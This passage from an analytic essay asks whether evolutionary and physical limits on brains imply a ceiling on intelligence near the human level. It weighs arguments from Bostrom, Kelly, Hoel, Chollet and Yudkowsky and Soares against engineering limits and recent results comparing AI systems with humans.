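### Routes that mutation could not take

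Some improvements may have been out of evolution's reach. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of silicon chips that assist nerve cells in computing. Such chips might have helped our ancestors a great deal, but no animal could have grown them. This explains why we lack the improvement only if evolution had no other way to get the same result. If nerve cells could have done the chips' job just as well, we would still have to explain why they don't.

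Simpler tools count as well. *What is Algernon's Law?* gives the example of iodised salt. The growing brain needs iodine, and because iodine is a chemical element, no mutation can make the body produce it. But iodised salt mostly prevents a deficiency, so it is a better example of a tool evolution lacked than of a way to raise a brain above its normal level. One commenter on *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a forum post that applies the challenge to methods of reasoning, gave the example of writing. Evolution could not have given us erasable skin and a finger that secretes ink, so the inventor of writing had a good answer to the challenge.

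Evolution can also get stuck when an improvement needs several changes that are harmful one at a time. The human appendix may be an example. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution may have been unable to shrink it step by step, even if people would have been better off without one. Yudkowsky expects something similar for the mind, where engineers could design sets of changes that compensate for one another, while evolution would need ages to assemble them. De Lussanet suggests that the folded cortex is a local optimum, which would be another example if he is right.

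There may also not have been enough time for helpful variants to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant that raises the number of offspring by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it. At 29 years each, that is about 270,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed. They call the variant recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but their figure fits a variant that helps with a single copy. A recessive variant that started out that rare would need about ten million generations.

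### Why the challenge cannot prove a ceiling

Critics have accused Bostrom and Sandberg of assuming that evolution produces the best possible design. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution makes their test for enhancements stricter. An enhancement that passes the stricter test deserves more confidence, but the test also raises more false alarms.

This is a good reply for someone choosing among treatments, but it does not help the argument for a ceiling. That argument relies on failing to find any good explanation for why a better brain did not evolve, except that none is possible. Such failures become unreliable evidence when we overrate evolution. A commenter on *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, who had spent half a master's thesis on the method, raised the related objection that a trait's history often reveals little about its mechanism. The mechanism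 determines whether someone can improve the trait.

The challenge has several plausible answers for brain size. If scarce food or a dangerous childhood stopped the growth, larger brains could be useful now. If larger brains would think more slowly and less well because of their wiring, they would not help under any conditions, but the models that predict this put the turning point far above our present size. When explanations conflict like this, Bostrom and colleagues recommend weighing their probabilities or collecting more evidence, neither of which would prove that we are at a maximum.

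### Below the limit and still hard to improve

Likewise, a brain with room for improvement is not necessarily easy to improve. Even if we knew that physics allowed a brain ten times as capable as ours, we still wouldn't know from that which change to make first, and the nearest small changes could all be harmful.

Engineers can plan several changes together, but they have to know which ones. If an improvement needs 5 particular changes out of 1,000 candidates, there are about 8 trillion sets of five to choose from, far too many for either engineers or evolution to try one by one. Engineers could narrow the choice only by understanding how the brain works, and Bostrom and Sandberg's case for caution begins with how little we understand it.

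Breeding experiments improved some kinds of learning in guppies and flies, but the animals became worse off in other ways, as the Algernon argument predicts for simple changes.

Yudkowsky accepted such trade-offs in his own proposal. He wanted to stimulate one mental ability from childhood so that it took over neurons from others, and he expected the person to lose more ability overall than she gained. He thought humanity might still benefit if she could solve problems that nobody else could. This could extend what people can do together without giving anyone a better brain overall, but it depends on surgery that nobody has shown to work.

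The improvements that the Algernon argument does least to rule out are often the hardest to make. A pill that blocks one protein is easy to try, but natural selection has probably acted on mutations with a similar effect many times. A coordinated change to hundreds of genes could easily never have arisen, but making one would require knowledge of the brain that no one yet has. The best hope of an improvement that is both new and easy is where our surroundings have changed, because the old reason for the limit may already be gone.

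## Ceiling arguments about brains applied to AI

Computers need not be made of nerve cells, so the difficulty of improving a brain is weak evidence about how capable a computer could become. A limit on brains implies a limit on machines only if the argument's last premise holds, that no other material works better than nerve cells. The best-known doubters of superhuman AI rarely defend that premise, and instead argue that intelligence of any kind must have a limit or that no single mind can be good at everything.

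### Doubts about minds far above ours

The writer Kevin Kelly calls superhuman AI a kind of myth. Kelly (2017) reasoned that intelligence must be finite because temperature, space, time and speed all are, as far as science knows. He asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He wanted those who expect far more capable minds to supply the evidence, though he did not claim to know that humans are at the maximum.

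Kelly's more developed argument is that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than any of us at arithmetic. Engineers face trade-offs, so they cannot make one machine best in every dimension. Kelly therefore expected machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine to exceed us in all of them. This claim covers all possible minds, so it concerns the physical limit, but it doesn't place that limit at the human level in any one skill.

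One of Kelly's supporting claims is out of date. He found no evidence that AI performance was doubling at regular intervals. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Task length is only one measure of performance, and its growth so far does not show where it will level off.

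The neuroscientist Erik Hoel took up Kelly's point about trade-offs in a 2017 essay, which he later updated on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, and concluded that true superintelligence is impossible. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorems, in which David Wolpert and William Macready proved that an algorithm's better performance on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another.

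Suppose a program has to guess whether the next light in a row will be red or green. Averaged over every possible row, guessing the same colour as the last light is right half the time, and so is guessing the opposite colour. If lights in the real world keep their colour nine times out of ten, guessing the same colour is right 90 per cent of the time and guessing the opposite only 10 per cent. The averages over all possible rows are still equal because guessing the opposite does better on rows that hardly ever occur.

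Hoel recognises that the theorems cover every conceivable problem, however unlikely, so he relies on a looser principle. He asks us to imagine an organism fitter than every species in every habitat. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks nobody could build such an organism, even though it is easy to define, and that the same is true of a mind that excels at all problems.

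This argument works against a mind that is best at everything, but it is much weaker against one that does most useful things better than we do. One reader replied to Hoel that the theorems do not stop humans from beating lizards at a huge variety of problems. The same reader noted that the speed of light is also a limit, yet machines can move far below it and still be very fast by human standards.

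Hoel has kept the principle but has since written that he now expects to see AI with general abilities equal to a human's in his lifetime. In a later post on The Intrinsic Perspective, he attributed to almost everyone who matters in AI the view that no rule of the universe keeps the playing field level once people build other intelligences.

### A ball that is nearly round

François Chollet, an AI researcher, goes further than Kelly and Hoel by specifying the maximum. According to Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. The best possible learner in this sense is a mathematical ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer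 can fully carry it out.

Chollet wrote that raising intelligence is like "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, so at some point any improvement is marginal. Alex Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to that point. The evidence is that people learn from very few examples. They score about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test this, and AI systems scored well below that when Towell wrote.

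The scores have since reversed. The ARC Prize Foundation (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles. This doesn't refute Chollet, because his definition concerns how little experience a system needs, and the model had learned from an enormous amount of text. But the human score doesn't support him much either, because to show that people are close to the ideal, we would need to know how well an ideal learner would do with one person's experience.

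Chollet leaves speed, working memory and perfect recall out of his definition of intelligence. He argues that people can mostly get these from tools such as notebooks and databases. Towell replies that a notebook only stores things. Someone who writes down 500 variables can still consider only about seven at a time, so they will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are viewed together. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers had failed to solve that problem for decades, even with supercomputers.

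Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is one of our tools. But if a machine that solves a problem no person can solve counts as part of human intelligence, no machine could ever exceed human intelligence, and his claim becomes safe but uninteresting. Even if we accept his definition of intelligence, the limit applies only to learning efficiency. A mind that learned as efficiently as we do, but thought thousands of times faster and held 500 variables at once, would be at Chollet's limit and far more capable than any person.

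Other recent doubts have nothing to do with brains. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2025) argues from "the physical reality of computation". An argument of that kind is at least about the right ceiling, since it concerns computers directly and doesn't depend on facts about neurons. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, doubts a particular method, so other designs might still reach human-level intelligence. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), the magazine Alliancy reported that he calls large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to it.

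### The case for a distant limit

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that being the cleverest animal doesn't mean we are near the peak of intelligence. He describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and says we filled that niche "because we got there first" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). The reasoning is that evolution raises ability slowly, while a civilisation grows quickly once a species can start one, so the first species to cross the threshold is likely to be only just above it.

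On one reading of the skulls, our ancestors had brains of today's size 300,000 years ago, but people started farming only about 12,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but never built cities. Something besides brain size, perhaps accumulated knowledge or a stable climate, must have determined when farming and cities appeared.

The argument also doesn't establish how high the ceiling is, since the minimum ability needed to start a civilisation could be close to the maximum that nerve cells allow. Bostrom's remark is about biological species, so it applies to the neuron limit and the ceilings below it. He is cautious about the other ceilings. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one part of the book, we do not know how smart a biological or artificial mind could be.

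Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue directly about the physical limit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, gives a calculation of speed. A transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers make chips, can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose that doing the work of one pulse takes 1,000 transistor operations, each of which has to wait for the one before. Then a machine would think faster than a person by a factor of

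10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

At that rate a year of thinking would take 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that such a mind would not need sleep and could copy itself. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on machines having better ideas than people. Even if machines could think no better than the best human scientists, a million of them could still work at high speed.

The figure of 1,000 sequential operations per pulse is an assumption, and the machine's advantage is inversely proportional to it. If one pulse needed a million operations in sequence, the advantage would fall to 10. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed a sequence much longer than 1,000. They also assume that people have already found the right calculations for the machine to do, which is the hard part.

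Thinking faster helps less when something other than thinking limits progress. Kelly's example is research on ageing, where scientists have to wait days, months or years for cells to react. A thinker 10,000 times as fast would wait just as long, though it might choose better experiments.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and Hoel, accepts that every mind has trade-offs but argues that ours mostly come from being an animal. Our brains have to fit through a birth canal, run on food and handle a social life in a small group. A machine does not need to do these things, so it can give up those abilities in exchange for others. The post also notes that among most people, different mental abilities are positively correlated, which is hard to reconcile with Hoel's view that abilities compete.

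Its case is strongest where a trade-off has a known biological cause, such as a narrow pelvis, and weaker where the cause is unknown. For instance, if people forget details because forgetting helps them generalise, an artificial mind might face the same trade-off.

### How far a signal can travel in one step

Of all the brain's trade-offs, the delay in its wiring is the one that transfers most directly to machines. Signals take time to cross any system, whatever its material. Cochrane and colleagues proposed that a brain works best when the time a signal needs to cross it matches the time of one processing step. The match does not give the exact optimum, even in their own model, but it is a reasonable guide to the rough size of a system whose parts have to work closely together:

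matched size = signal speed × time per step

A brain with pulses travelling at 10 metres a second and steps of 10 milliseconds has a matched size of 10 centimetres, the distance a pulse travels in one step. A computer can take a step every nanosecond (a billionth of a second), and a signal in a good cable or glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the computer's matched size is about 20 centimetres.

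| System | Signal speed | Time per step | Matched size | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 m/s | 10 ms | 10 cm | 100 |
| Computer with fast links | 200,000 km/s | 1 ns | 20 cm | 1 billion |
| Computer with signals at a tenth of light speed | 30,000 km/s | 1 ns | 3 cm | 1 billion |
| Computer with steps a thousand times shorter | 200,000 km/s | 0.001 ns | 0.2 mm | 1 trillion |
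| Computer with steps as slow as the brain's | 200,000 km/s | 10 ms | 2,000 km | 100 |

The brain and the computer with fast links come out at nearly the same size by coincidence. The computer's signals travel 20 million times as fast as the brain's, but its steps are one ten-millionth as long, so the two differences almost cancel. At that similar size, the computer still takes ten million times as many steps per second.

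A computer that took only 100 steps a second, like the brain in this model, could be 2,000 kilometres across before delays became as troublesome as they are in our brains. In practice, the equipment that routes messages through a network would add its own delays, but the gap is so wide that they hardly affect the comparison. The size limit Cochrane's group found for brains comes from slow pulses, which machines do not have.

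Anders Sandberg made similar calculations in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015), a blog post about planet-sized computers. He estimates that a signal takes about 0.3 of a processing step to cross a chip, assuming it travels at a tenth of the speed of light. In the human brain, the ratio of travel time to step time ranges from about 0.1 to 10, so the two match only approximately even there. If a part has to send a request and wait for the answer, the largest workable size halves.

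A faster machine therefore has to be smaller if all its parts are to stay synchronized, but not all of them need to be. Sandberg suggests a hierarchy in which small, fast units exchange results at a slower pace, much as computers do over the internet. Brains may already work a little like this, since larger ones have more tightly knit local networks and fewer long connections. With this arrangement, the trade-off between speed and size makes a large machine less unified but does not stop it from becoming more capable.

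### Noise, heat and diminishing returns

Noise, which makes axons thinner than about 100 nanometres unreliable, also limits computer parts. Sandberg lists thermal noise, cosmic rays and quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak through a barrier too thin to stop them. Engineers therefore cannot shrink transistors indefinitely.

They do have ways around noise that are hard to build into an axon. One is to do each calculation on three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail together, which happens about

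3 × (1/1,000)² ≈ 3 times in a million

This requires three times as many parts. A computer's clock also brings signals back into step on every cycle, whereas the timing errors in Faisal and Laughlin's simulated axons grew with distance. So we can't learn anything about the smallest useful transistor by measuring the smallest useful axon, or vice versa.

Heat is a harder problem for computers than for brains. The brain gives off about 14 milliwatts per cubic centimetre. Sandberg assumes 100 watts per cubic centimetre, about 7,000 times as much, for a computer built from processors like those of 2015. A ball of such processors 20 centimetres across, the matched size for fast links, would produce about 420 kilowatts. Engineers would have to space the processors out to cool them, which would lengthen the signal delays again.

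Brains and computers face the same trade-off between cooling and distance, but an engineer has more options. She can pump coolant at any temperature, attach radiators larger than the machine, or run the machine more slowly. In one design that Sandberg considers, slowing the logic to 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat per unit of volume a thousandfold. The machine can then be made large enough to do more computing in total. Estimates of the room for improvement in energy per operation range from Yudkowsky's very rough factor of a million to the factor of about ten that *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay, gives for the brain's wiring alone.

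In the long run, all these limits leave computers a lot of room to surpass the brain. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviews an estimate that a molecular memory could store a bit in about 10 atoms, or about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The human brain has about 7 × 10¹⁰ synapses per cubic centimetre. Even if each synapse stores several bits, molecular memory would be billions of times denser, though nobody has built one like this. Sandberg thinks it quite probable that people could build computers much faster, denser and larger than any evolved being.

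Of the limits in the brain argument, diminishing returns are the most likely to apply to machines. Some problems grow so fast that extra speed hardly helps. If a planner has 30 options at each move and checks every sequence, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work. A machine ten million times as fast can therefore search fewer than five moves further in the same time. Kelly quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who similarly expects AI to rise one level at a time, with each level needing exponentially more computation.

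The example assumes that the planner checks everything, and better methods avoid most of that work. Still, running ten million times faster clearly does not make a system ten million times as intelligent.

An animal's body couldn't supply a brain improvement that needed ten times the energy, whereas a company can buy ten times as many chips if it expects to earn the money back. Laughlin's curve of diminishing returns might have the same shape for brains and machines, but animals have to stop much earlier on it.

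### Results against the best humans

Contests between people and machines offer more direct evidence about the physical limit. If a machine does a task better than the best person, physics must allow more skill at that task than people have. A win like this does not show how much more skill is possible, or anything about other tasks.

Chess is the oldest famous case. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Cochrane's group noted that people had once believed such games would always be beyond computers. Deep Blue won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess.

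Programming contests require a wider range of reasoning. At the 2025 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 in the same time, and Google DeepMind reported that its system had solved 10. The problems were new, but they came with precise statements and automatic tests, which everyday programming often lacks.

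Persuasion is harder to dismiss as an artificial game, since our ancestors lived in groups where persuading others presumably mattered. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. If the result holds, human persuasion had not reached its maximum, even though selection probably favoured it.

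The newest results are more mixed. ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's test, requires the player to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI. The like-for-like result, with the standard software, is below the human level, though the best score in March was under 1 per cent.

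In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it has not released. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a computer has checked many of the proofs, but the rest could contain errors. A correct proof of a result that nobody had managed to prove would be evidence that human mathematicians were not at the limit. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people had tried, because some problems stay open for lack of interest.

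AI systems still do worse than people at some open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

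These failures are not evidence for a physical limit near our level. People do research and solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so physics evidently allows both. But the failures are a reason not to treat the victories as a measure of general intelligence, which requires doing well at many kinds of work, including work where nobody has defined success in advance.

### How far knowledge of neurons reaches

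A scientist who has spent a career measuring neurons is worth taking seriously when they say that intelligence is near its limit, but their expertise covers nerve cells. TechRadar's *Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution* quotes Laughlin and Bullmore on the limits of brains. Laughlin says that brains' energy needs are demanding enough to limit our performance, and Bullmore says that "you pay a price for intelligence" because better connections use more energy and space. The same article mentions an executive at the chip-maker Nvidia who had declared the end of Moore's law, the trend for computing performance to double about every two years. The claims about brains and chips rest on separate evidence, but a reader could easily conclude that both had reached the same limit.

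The scientists in Fox's Scientific American article had claimed even less. They generally agreed that the question of a limit on neuron-based intelligence was worth thinking about. Balasubramanian said he had never seen it discussed, even in science fiction.

Some specialists who discuss limits on brains do not extend them to machines. In *Peak Intelligence* (2019), the neurologist Steven Novella accepted that the human brain may have hard limits on what it can understand, but pointed out that our machines would not share them. Cochrane's team, which made the boldest claim about brains, expected silicon to keep improving. The neuroscientist Hoel did argue for a limit on machines, but he based his case on theorems about algorithms and an analogy with evolution, which specialists in those subjects are better placed to judge.

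Neuroscience firmly establishes only a minimum for the physical limit. The human brain exists, so physics allows a human-level mind that weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. Knowledge of neurons can help estimate the fitness optimum, the design limit and the neuron limit, but not how much better another material might do.

Machine intelligence could still have a ceiling near the human level for reasons outside physics. Sandberg's 1999 review names but leaves aside several "software limits", including the difficulty of the problems and our ability to write efficient and correct programs. Nobody has shown that any of these limits lies near the human level, or measured how far above it they are.

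Findings about brains therefore give governments and companies little reason to expect AI to stop improving near human ability. They also give no reason to expect AI to pass that level soon. Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation works only once people know which computations to run. Ordinary computers have run more than a billion steps a second since the early 2000s, but for most of that time no program on them could hold a sensible conversation.
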